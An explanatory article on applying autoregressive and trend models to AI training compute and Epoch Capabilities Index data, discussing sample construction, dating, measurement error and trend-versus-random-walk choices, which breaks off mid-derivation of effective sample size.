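# Fitting autoregressive trend models to AI training compute and capability data

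## What an autoregressive trend model is and why AI data strain it

An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series from its past values. Economists fit such models to quarterly output, prices and unemployment. When a series also grows steadily, they add a term for time, which makes the model an autoregressive trend model. AI forecasters would like to apply this kind of model to training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and to the score of the best AI system at each date.

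Forecasters usually want to know the size of the largest training run, or the best capability score, one to three years ahead. Compute forecasts matter to governments because some rules depend on training compute. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the United States' AI Diffusion Framework set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models such rules will cover up to 2028. For capability, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale and finds that the best models gain 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Three more years at that pace would add 1.65 units by October 2028.

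### Growth on a logarithmic scale

According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models (those at or near the record when released) has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. On an ordinary scale, the latest models are so large that most earlier ones look close to zero. On a logarithmic scale, the series is a straight line, because multiplying by 5 adds the same amount, log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.70, each year.

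Forecasters quote such growth either as a yearly factor or as a doubling time. For a yearly factor g,

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

With g = 5, this gives 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. Conversely, a doubling time of m months gives g = 2^(12/m). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that Amodei and Hernandez found a doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is a g of about 11.5.

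Small differences in the yearly growth factor become large after three years. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI refitted the compute trend 500 times, each time on models drawn at random with replacement from its data. The 10th percentile of the growth factor was 3.74 a year and the 90th was 4.62. After three years, these factors would make training runs 52 and 99 times as large as today's, while the dashboard's factor of 5 would make them 125 times as large.

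Some capability scores can be modeled without taking logarithms. Epoch AI estimates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model, from many benchmarks. The ECI frontier rises roughly in a straight line, and has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

### From a straight line to an autoregression

The simplest trend model is

yₜ = a + bt + eₜ

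Here yₜ is the value of the series in period t (t = 1, 2, 3, ...), such as the logarithm of compute or the record ECI score in a given quarter. The line has height a at t = 0 and rises by b each period, and the error eₜ is the actual value minus the line's value. To forecast, one extends the line. The usual fit treats each error as unrelated to the one before it, so even if the latest record is far above the line, the forecast for next quarter is back on the line.

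An autoregressive model of order one, or AR(1), gives the last value a say:

yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The constant is c, the coefficient φ (phi) measures how much of the previous value carries over, and εₜ is the new shock in period t. For example, suppose a release lifts the record ECI score 4 points above its trend, a little over three months of growth at 14 points a year, and there are no further shocks. If the gap between score and trend follows an AR(1) with no constant, each quarter's gap is φ times the one before.

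| φ | Start | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 1.0 × 4 = 4 | 1.0 × 4 = 4 | 1.0 × 4 = 4 |
| 1.05 | 4 | 1.05 × 4 = 4.2 | 1.05 × 4.2 = 4.41 | 1.05 × 4.41 = 4.63 |

With φ = 0.5, the surprise has almost disappeared within a year, and a forecaster can ignore it. With φ = 1.0, the surprise is permanent, so the series keeps growing at its old pace but stays 4 points above its old path. With φ = 1.05, the gap grows and reaches 7.2 points after three years. It is hard to distinguish 1.0 from 1.05 using a short series, although the two values give quite different forecasts.

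The general model has p lags (a lag is an earlier value used as a predictor), a constant and a trend:

yₜ = c + dt + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + φ₂yₜ₋₂ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

The coefficients φ₁ to φₚ multiply the values from one to p periods back, and d is the coefficient on time. The shocks εₜ are white noise, meaning they have mean zero, have the same variance σ² in every period and are uncorrelated with one another. *Autoregressions*, the guide to the AR routine in the Python library statsmodels, gives the same equation in slightly different notation, with optional seasonal terms and outside predictors such as compute.

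The coefficient d equals the growth rate only when φ = 0. A trend line a + bt with AR(1) errors can be written in the form above, with d = b(1 − φ) and c = a(1 − φ) + bφ. If a series grows by 3.5 points a quarter and φ = 0.5, d is only 1.75, because the lagged value accounts for the other half of the growth. At φ = 1 the time term vanishes and c equals 3.5. The model is then a random walk with drift, in which the series moves each quarter by an average step plus a shock, and the effect of each shock is permanent. At φ = 0 the model is a plain straight line. The same equation therefore covers both models, and in principle the data could be used to choose between them.

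### Four terms for what goes wrong

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series, or of its errors, with its own earlier values. An autoregression uses this correlation to predict each value from earlier ones. But autocorrelation also means that neighbouring observations partly repeat each other, so 14 autocorrelated quarters usually give a less precise estimate of a trend than 14 independent ones would.

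A unit root is the property that makes shocks permanent. An AR(1) model has one when φ = 1, and an AR(p) model has one when its φ coefficients add up to 1.

Multicollinearity means that predictors move together so closely that the data cannot separate their effects. This is almost unavoidable in a steadily rising series, because the date and the previous two quarters' values all rise together. Raising one coefficient and lowering another then barely changes the fit. Training compute rises with them too, so adding it as a predictor makes the problem worse.

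A structural break is a lasting change in the level, slope or dynamics of a series. The ECI probably has one. It has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, while Epoch AI gives 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The change would have made a forecast from September 2024 less accurate, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that its own straight-line method, applied then, would have slightly underestimated what followed.

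### What AI forecasters fit at present

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) divides quantitative forecasting of advanced AI into expert surveys, prediction markets, compute-centric models and extrapolation of empirical trends. Language models drafted the text of this RAND review and researchers checked it. Autoregressions would belong under trend extrapolation, where published work mostly fits straight or bent lines to the logarithms of the data.

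The best-known trend line comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Its researchers first estimate each model's horizon, then regress the logarithm of the horizon on release date by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which proposes a competing hypothesis, the original line rests on 15 state-of-the-art models and has an R² of 0.98, meaning that it accounts for 98% of the variation. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because any series that climbs steadily has a high R² against time, including a random walk with drift, which has no fixed line to return to. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) also point out, in *On the estimation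 and validity of AI time horizons*, that the horizons are estimated without using release dates, so the exponential pattern is purely empirical and does not come from a theory of growth built into the measurement.

Other papers have taken the method further than the data comfortably allow. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a least-squares line to the 80% horizons of ten models and extends it to the end of 2030, five years past the last observation. The ten are the models with "gpt" in their names, which are not the same set as the models that held the record. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) uses the straight line within a larger model, in which an S-shaped curve links task length to the chance of success and a linear trend in release date shifts the whole curve. The paper's preferred measure is the change in success rates, which is sensible because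 when the curve is nearly flat, even a trivial improvement translates into a very short doubling time.

Some AI trends need a line whose slope changes. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, expresses each system's skill as a multiplier on compute and plots the multiplier's logarithm against the ECI. The trend changes at GPT-5.2, so the paper fits separate lines before and after. On the later line, the multiplier doubles every 4.6 ECI points.

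Some authors have tried curves. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts benchmark scores from an input variable using an S-curve, which suits benchmarks with a maximum score of 100%. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without written-out reasoning, compares exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends. It keeps the exponential partly because the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date, and that date varies widely when the data are resampled. A forum post, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, shows how much forecasts depend on the choice of curve. It refits METR's task results with four shapes of trend in ability, all of which fit the past about equally well. The 95% range for reaching a horizon of 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033 under the linear shape (exponential growth of the horizon),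 and from July 2028 to March 2032 under the quadratic shape.

All these models forecast from the date or some other input, and none uses the last observed value as a predictor. A limited search of preprints and the web found no published fits to frontier training compute or frontier capability that used AR models, ARIMA models (which add differencing and past shocks), state-space models (which separate an unobserved trend from measurement noise) or vector autoregressions (which let several series predict one another).

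In the closest related work, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) score fixed models on questions from successive months and years, then forecast their accuracy on the next period's questions. They tested 19 open-source models on 12 datasets, several of which span more than a decade. On yearly data, repeating the last observed accuracy cut the average error by roughly a third compared with using the mean of all past accuracies. On monthly data, all the time-series methods they tried, including ARIMA, did better still. Recent values therefore help to predict AI performance where the record is long. But each series tracks how one unchanging model copes with newer questions, so it provides little information about how fast new models improve. *Code, Capital, and Clusters* (2026) also fits ARIMA models, but to the number of AI companies in the United Kingdom.

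Sarma and colleagues criticize AI forecasting for drawing on a narrow set of methods and recommend bringing in econometricians. But an econometrician would first check whether there are enough observations to fit an autoregressive trend model.

### Equations and unknowns

An AR(3) with a constant and a trend has six unknowns: c, d, φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and the error variance σ². Each equation relates one value to the three before it, so the first three values have no equations. A quarterly series of record ECI scores covering three and a half years has 14 values, which leaves 11 equations for estimating the six unknowns.

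| Model, fitted to 14 values | Equations | Coefficients | Equations to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| AR(1) with trend | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| AR(3) with trend | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| AR(6) with trend | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Each further lag reduces the number of spare equations by two, because it removes one equation at the start of the series and adds one coefficient to estimate. The estimate of σ², on which every statement about forecast error depends, comes from the spare equations. With six lags none remain, so the model would normally fit every usable point exactly and give no indication of how wrong its next forecast might be. A single break in level and slope adds two coefficients to the AR(3) and cuts its spare equations from six to four.

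Autoregressive methods come from fields with more data. In a statsmodels example on monthly growth in American housing starts since 1959, an AR(3) has 790 usable observations and an AR(13) has 780, so losing ten to the extra lags makes little difference. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Time Series Regression and Forecasting* works with 228 quarters of macroeconomic data and restricts itself to consecutive, evenly spaced observations. AI developers instead release models when they are ready, sometimes several in a month and then none for a quarter.

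Modeling compute and capability together worsens the data shortage. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 selected systems and found only seven with both a compute estimate and a METR 50% horizon. Developers of closed models often do not disclose compute, and none of the open-weight systems in the sample had a horizon. Seven consecutive systems give only six steps from one system to the next, and a vector autoregression with one lag, a constant and a trend would have to estimate four coefficients from them in each of its two equations.

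Even the 11 equations in the ECI example overstate how much data there is. A record series never falls, so in any quarter without a new record it repeats its previous value, and the fit counts the repeat as a new observation.

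## Turning model releases into a time series

To turn irregular releases into one value per period, a forecaster has to decide which models to include, which date to give each one, how long each period is, and what to enter when a period has no release. Different choices produce different series from the same releases.

Most of the necessary data is in one table, which Epoch AI published with a short analysis of how long GPT-4 led the ECI. For each model, the table lists an ECI score, two dates and, where one exists, an estimate of training compute. The analysis appeared in the week of 8 July 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

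### Which models count

The strictest rule keeps only record holders. If we take the best score on each release date, the July table has 17 of them, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. This rule suits forecasts of how good the best system will be. But a record is the highest of several uncertain scores, so record holders will tend to be models whose scores are too high. Small revisions to the scores can also change which models are kept. In July, GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.29 points and Claude Fable 5 had 161.00, so Fable 5 never held the record. A later edition of Epoch AI's scores, which includes models from August, puts Fable 5 at 162.48 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.71, making Fable 5 a record holder.

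A model can also miss the record because it has been tested on too few benchmarks. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four. The July table has no score for Grok 4 Heavy or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, two expensive systems from the summer of 2025.

A looser rule keeps every model that was near the record on release. For its analysis of training compute, Epoch AI dropped models fine-tuned from an existing base model, then kept those that ranked in the top 10 by compute when they came out. That left 63 models released since 2018. Keeping the top 5 or the top 15 instead did not change the growth rate by a statistically significant amount, and starting in 2017 or 2019 changed it little. With the larger sample, the slope depends less on any single model. But that slope describes typical growth near the frontier, and the compute used for the largest run can grow faster than that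 for a year or more. The 63 models are also not independent observations, since many share a developer or a generation of chips.

Some analysts select releases by name, as in the fit described above to models with "gpt" in their names. This is reasonable for a question about one developer, but for the whole field it makes the series depend on marketing, and a developer that renames its flagship model drops out of the data.

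Each model should enter the series only once, whatever rule is used to build it. The July table has at least seven rows for Claude Opus 4.6, one for each amount of reasoning the testers allowed, all with the same score of 155.55. A regression on the raw rows would count that model at least seven times.

### Which date

Each row of the July table has a publication date and a version release date, which can be months apart. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. The dates for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro are more misleading. The version that scored 132.7 came out in September 2024, but its listed publication date is that of the original model, February 2024. Sorting by publication date therefore places the score seven months too early.

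| Quarter | Record by release date | Step | Record by publication date | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 126.9 | 1.1 | 132.7 | 6.9 |
| Q2 2024 | 130.0 | 3.1 | 132.7 | 0 |
| Q3 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 136.6 | 3.9 |
| Q4 2024 | 142.7 | 6.1 | 147.1 | 10.5 |
| Q1 2025 | 144.9 | 2.2 | 147.1 | 0 |
| Q2 2025 | 148.0 | 3.1 | 148.0 | 0.9 |

Both versions gain 22.2 points over the six quarters, so a straight line through either would have a similar slope. But an autoregression depends on how each step relates to the one before, and growth speeds up and then slows down in the version that uses release dates, while it alternates between jumps and standstills in the version that uses publication dates.

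Release dates are better for forecasting what people can use, but they can be wrong. Epoch AI dated the first Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 April 2025 in an earlier edition, but the July table lists 25 March. The April date would move the model into the second quarter, leaving the first quarter of 2025 at 142.7 with no growth. For compute, the natural date is the end of the training run, but developers seldom publish it.

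### What spacing

The simplest spacing is release order, which numbers the records 1, 2, 3, and so on. No periods are empty and no values repeat. But the time between records varies widely. GPT-4 kept its lead for 352 days, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost it to o3 after 22. The median lead since GPT-4's has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news report on Epoch AI's analysis. With release-order spacing, φ measures how much carries over from one record to the next, whether three weeks or a year separates them. Forecasting the end of 2027 would also require forecasting how many records will be set before then.

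Calendar periods avoid this. Of the 40 months from March 2023 to June 2026, 17 have a new record. The same span covers 14 quarters, and every quarter since the start of 2024 has one. However, quarterly spacing discards records that another model beat within the same quarter. This removes GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, leaving 11 of the 17 records.

The value on the last day of each period is safer to use than the period's average, because averaging blends neighbouring days and so creates correlation by itself. If a series is a random walk with independent daily steps, successive changes in its quarterly averages still have a correlation of about 0.25.

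A continuous-time model keeps all the releases and their actual dates. Let u be the gap between a score and its trend, and let Δ be the time from one release to the next. Then

u(s + Δ) = e^(−κΔ) u(s) + shock

where κ (kappa) is the rate at which the gap closes. The shock has variance v(1 − e^(−2κΔ)), where v is the variance of the gap in the long run. This is an AR(1) whose φ depends on the waiting time. Suppose half of a gap remains after one quarter, as with φ = 0.5 in the quarterly model. After the 22 days between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, 85% of it would remain. After GPT-4's 352 days, only 7% would. When no gap ever closes, the model turns into a random walk whose shocks have a variance proportional to the waiting time.

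The continuous-time model has no more coefficients than the AR(1) and is the natural choice for a top-10 series with uneven gaps, but it fits a series of record holders less well. An AI model enters the record series only by beating the previous best, so every observed step is positive, whereas the shocks in the equation can have either sign. The time between records also depends on the strength of the current record holder, since a strong model like GPT-4 takes longer to beat, but the equation treats the dates as given.

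### The running example

The example uses the July 2026 table and takes the highest score among models released by the end of each quarter. It starts with GPT-4 because earlier scores are too uncertain. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 but advises caution with estimates from before 2023. For GPT-3.5, from March 2022, the earlier edition of the index gives an interval from 104 to 122, which is wider than the amount the highest score rose over the following two years.

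| t | Quarter | Record holder | ECI, July edition | Step | ECI, later edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | – | 126.2 |
| 2 | Q2 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 0 | 126.2 |
| 3 | Q3 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 0 | 126.2 |
| 4 | Q4 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 0 | 126.2 |
| 5 | Q1 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.9 | 1.1 | 126.5 |
| 6 | Q2 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3.1 | 130.0 |
| 7 | Q3 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 | 136.6 |
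| 8 | Q4 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.1 | 142.7 |
| 9 | Q1 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.9 | 2.2 | 144.6 |
| 10 | Q2 2025 | o3-pro | 148.0 | 3.1 | 147.5 |
| 11 | Q3 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.0 | 150.0 |
| 12 | Q4 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 4.7 | 155.1 |
| 13 | Q1 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 3.2 | 158.6 |
| 14 | Q2 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 3.4 | 162.5 |

The last value in the later edition is for Claude Fable 5. Of the scores that appear in several editions, o3-pro's changed the most, falling from 148.75 in the earlier edition to 147.51 in the later one. The example uses 148.0.

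A straight line fitted to the 14 values rises by 3.08 points a quarter, or 12.3 a year. This is lower than the 14 points a year since September 2024, because the example includes the flat year after GPT-4.

The example stops at 161.3, the value for the second quarter of 2026, because the July table has no value for the third quarter. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, which would make the next step 4.7. But that score comes from a newer estimate of the whole scale, so the step would combine progress with changes from re-estimation.

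### What to do between releases

GPT-4's score fills four rows of the example. The three repeats are real observations if a forecaster wants the best score available on a given date, since 125.8 is the correct value for September 2023. But they don't measure what developers could build at the time. They show only that nobody had released anything better, and work on Claude 3 Opus was presumably under way.

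Interpolation, which draws a line from each record to the next, removes the repeats but creates a worse problem by leaking future data into a backtest (a forecast from a past date, scored against what followed). Between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, it would add about 0.27 points each quarter. Nobody could have calculated that figure in 2023, since it depends on a score from February 2024.

The third option is to leave the empty quarters missing. State-space models can handle gaps because they update their trend estimate only when an observation arrives. An ordinary autoregression has to drop every equation that contains a missing value. In the example, treating the three repeated values as missing would remove four of the AR(1)'s 13 equations.

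Shorter periods make the repeats far more common. A daily series from 14 March 2023 to 30 June 2026 would have 1,205 rows but only 17 distinct values, because the record changed on 16 days after the first. The other 1,188 rows add no information, since anyone can reconstruct them from the 17 scores and their dates.

Suppose a forecaster enters each of the 14 quarterly rows 3 times, as if the data were monthly, or 91 times, as if they were daily. The fitted slope stays the same. Its standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate may be off, shrinks because standard regression software treats every row as an independent observation.

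| Copies of each row | Rows | Slope per quarter | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 3.08 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 42 | 3.08 | 0.11 |
| 91 | 1,274 | 3.08 | 0.02 |

Copying alone has made the estimate appear ten times more precise. Even the 0.21 is probably too small, because the errors in the quarterly fit are autocorrelated. The fitted line is above the data in late 2023 and 2024 and below them in 2025.

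Carrying the record forward also pushes φ towards 1. In the daily series, 98.7% of the steps are zero, so yesterday's value nearly always equals today's. Part of the increase in φ would occur in any smoothly moving series sampled more often, since a quarterly φ of 0.5 corresponds to a monthly φ of 0.79 and a daily φ of 0.992. A daily φ close to 1 is therefore little evidence that shocks are permanent. Sampling the same history more often doesn't help a forecaster find out whether they are, but a longer history or more independent developers would.

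### The compute record

The July table also gives a record series for training compute. It consists of the six models that each had a higher estimate than any earlier-published model in the table.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Confident |
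| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Likely |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |

Using release dates leaves only five. xAI published Grok 3 ten days before GPT-4.5 came out, but the version that was tested followed in April, after GPT-4.5 had already scored higher.

This is the record among benchmarked models since GPT-4. The full record since GPT-3 in 2020 has to come from Epoch AI's main database of more than 3,700 models. That database would add the large runs of 2020 to 2022, but it could also remove points. If Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, with more than 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor Llama 3.1-405B set a record. A complete list would still be short because compute records are rare.

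The record grew 24-fold in the 2.3 years from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or about 3.9-fold a year. That is within Epoch AI's resampled range of 3.74 to 4.62. But the step from Llama 3.1-405B to Grok 3 accounts for 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, so an autoregression fitted to these six points would largely reflect that step.

After July 2025, the compute data are too incomplete to show the trend. In the table's 2026 entries, the closed models have no compute estimate. The largest estimate is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, which is about one fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Plotting the largest estimate in each year would therefore show an apparent collapse in training compute in 2026.

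Non-disclosure explains such a fall much better than a real decline does. In the sample that Costa audited in August 2026, all 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, while 19 of the 27 closed ones did not. The 19 include every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Developers of open models publish their parameter counts and often the amount of training data, from which anyone can estimate compute. Closed developers increasingly withhold both. The visible maximum is then the largest run whose details are public, which may be far from the frontier.

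Training compute can also actually fall from one model to the next. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is about a sixth of the figure for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 scores 12 points higher on the ECI. OpenAI may have shifted effort from larger training runs to other methods. There are no compute estimates for the closed models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can tell how far any such shift went.

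The record rule hides this problem but does not solve it, because the series would stay at 5.0 × 10²⁶ from July 2025 onwards and the flat stretch would look like a slowdown in a regression. Costa warns that treating the missing values as random turns a pattern of disclosure into a statistical assumption. Ending the compute series in July 2025 is safer. A more ambitious fit could keep the later quarters and treat 5.0 × 10²⁶ as a lower bound for each, although the bound would not show how much higher the true record is.

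### Errors that models share

Capability scores are estimates, and the effect of their errors on an autoregression depends on whether models share them. An error in one model's score moves the steps before and after it in opposite directions, which makes successive steps negatively correlated. If a random walk has shocks and independent measurement errors of equal variance, for example, the correlation is −1/3, which an analyst can in principle detect. Errors shared by many models do not produce this pattern. They can shift, stretch or bend the whole series, and adding observations from the same source does not average them out.

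ECI scores have shared errors because Epoch AI estimates them all together. New models or benchmark results can slightly shift the scores of models whose own data have not changed. Epoch AI also keeps adding benchmarks. Its newsletter of 8 July 2026 reported 13 newly tracked benchmarks, seven of which feed into the index. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores can change.

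Re-estimation barely changes the straight-line slope in the running example, which is 3.08 points a quarter in the July edition and 3.10 in the later one. The individual steps change more. Growth in the first quarter of 2024 falls from 1.1 to 0.3 points, and growth in the third quarter of 2025 rises from 2.0 to 2.5. Re-estimation is therefore a bigger problem for an autoregression, which is fitted to only 13 steps, than for a trend line.

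The stated uncertainty is larger than most of these revisions. In the later edition, the 90% intervals are 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro, both wider than a typical quarter's growth. Adding these intervals to a forecast as independent noise would be wrong, because neighbouring models share part of the error, and that part cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

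Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Scores from before and after the change should not be combined in one time series. The numbers differ even between two pages from the autumn of 2026. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 166 on 23 October. At 14 points a year, that difference equals more than seven weeks of progress. Anyone who updates a series should download the whole history again and refit it.

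Benchmark scores can also be too high for many models at once, because developers may report their best results or optimise for well-known tests. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations and collects independent leaderboards to limit selective reporting, but acknowledges that optimisation for benchmarks can still inflate some scores. If this optimisation increases over time, it will account for part of the measured trend in capability.

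METR estimates time horizons from a single suite of tasks, which has a ceiling. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends on the few it still fails, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Its chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Near the ceiling, an estimate becomes a lower bound, so a fit that treats it as exact may show a slowdown caused by the test. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Because the correction affected recent models most, it changed the slope of the trend as well as its level.

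Switching versions of the suite has a larger effect. Costa compared the seven systems with horizons on both METR Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1 and regressed the log of the new horizon on the log of the old one. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which leaves the growth rate unchanged. The estimate was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a tenfold increase on the old version corresponds to a 16-fold increase on the new one. Appending new values to an old series would therefore create a jump in the growth rate where the two meet.

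Seven systems are too few to estimate the stretch precisely. The slope ranges from 1.126 to 1.275 depending on which one is dropped, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 common systems. The regression also ignores error in the old values. Such error normally flattens a fitted slope, so the true stretch may be greater. Still, it is clear enough that a forecaster should use one version throughout.

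A second, independent series would help separate progress from quirks of measurement, but such series are scarce. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, such as benchmark scores and field experiments, 52 come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. The results come from 16 named sources, but weighting each source by its share of the results makes them equivalent to only 1.85 equally represented sources. All 52 horizons depend on the same tasks and modelling choices, so they cannot show whether a change in the trend came from AI systems or from METR's suite.

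Nguyen and Fithian found in October 2026 that the horizon scale itself is uneven. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the human time for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, f, and estimated its shape from the successes and failures of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In one of their models, the chance p that a system solves a task of human length t follows

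log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βf(log₂ t)

where α is the system's ability and β is positive and the same for all systems. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side equals zero. The curve turned out to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks of 20 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks of 3 minutes.

Where f is flat, a small gain in ability raises the horizon across a wide range of task lengths. If f were a tenth as steep in one region as elsewhere, the same gain would produce ten times as many doublings there. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their models also predicted held-out results better than METR's original approach. The human times are rough, since 29% of them are expert values that replace missing or invalid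 timings.

The authors do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. But the flat region covers almost four doublings, and GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, is near its lower end. If ability improved at a constant rate, the log horizon would rise quickly as models crossed this region and more slowly afterward. In an autoregression, the crossing would appear as a run of positive shocks followed by a run of negative ones, so AI progress would seem to have a persistence that actually came from the choice of tasks.

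## Deciding between a fixed trend and a random walk

Before choosing how many lags to use, a forecaster has to decide whether the series returns to a fixed trend line, because that determines what the lags describe. In a trend-stationary series they describe how fast the series returns to its line after a shock, while in a random walk with drift, which has no such line, they can only describe how one quarter's step relates to earlier steps.

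For the 14 ECI values, choosing between a fixed trend and a random walk barely changes the central forecast but greatly changes the uncertainty around it. The spread in the table below is one standard deviation of future shocks and excludes uncertainty about the growth rate. The fixed-trend columns assume that 59% of any gap from the trend carries over to the next quarter, as estimated below.

| Quarters ahead | Fixed trend: forecast | Fixed trend: spread | Random walk: forecast | Random walk: spread |
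|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Q3 2026) | 163.7 | 2.5 | 164.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 (Q2 2027) | 172.2 | 3.1 | 172.2 | 4.4 |
| 12 (Q2 2029) | 196.7 | 3.2 | 194.1 | 7.5 |

Under a fixed trend, old shocks fade as new ones arrive, so the spread levels off at about 3.2 points. Under a random walk, every shock stays in the series, so the spread grows with the square root of the horizon and after three years is more than twice as wide as under a fixed trend.

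Wrongly assuming a fixed trend can lead to large forecast errors. In *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, Stock and Watson (1988) call forecasts made by extending a straight line "simple, intuitively appealing, and wrong". They fitted one line to US real output per head in the 1950s and another to the 1960s, then extended both to the late 1980s. The two forecasts ended far from each other and from actual output, and the bands around them were not a reliable guide to the error.

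### The straight-line fit

Least squares gives the line

ŷₜ = 116.6 + 3.08t

where t runs from 1 (Q1 2023) to 14 (Q2 2026). The slope is the 12.3 points a year found earlier, with a usual standard error of 0.84 a year and an R² of 0.95. Taken at face value, these figures put growth between 10.5 and 14.1 points a year with 95% confidence.

The residuals, which are the actual values minus the line, show why nobody should take them at face value. The first is +6.1. They then fall steadily to −5.1 in the first half of 2024, climb back above zero by the end of that year and finish at +1.6. Independent errors would jump about much more. Two statistics measure the pattern, with eₜ as the residual in quarter t:

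r = Σeₜeₜ₋₁ / Σeₜ² = 70.1 / 119.1 = 0.59

DW = Σ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)² / Σeₜ² = 58.6 / 119.1 = 0.49

The lag-1 autocorrelation of the residuals (r) and the Durbin-Watson statistic (DW) both measure whether neighbouring residuals are related. DW is close to 2 when they are unrelated and close to 0 when each nearly repeats the last. With 14 observations and one predictor, a DW below about 1.05 is evidence of positive autocorrelation at the 5% level. Textbooks often give the shortcut DW ≈ 2(1 − r), which would be 0.82 here. The shortcut is inaccurate for this short series because it ignores the first and last residuals, and the first alone accounts for almost a third of the total squared error.

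### How many observations the 14 quarters are worth

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the autocorrelated ones. The standard derivation uses the variance of an average. If n values have variance σ² and the correlation between values k periods apart is rᵏ, as in an AR(1), then

Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2Σ(1 − k/n)rᵏ], summing over k = 1 to n − 1

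In a long series the terms k/n hardly matter, and the bracket approaches 1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r). An average of m independent values has variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives

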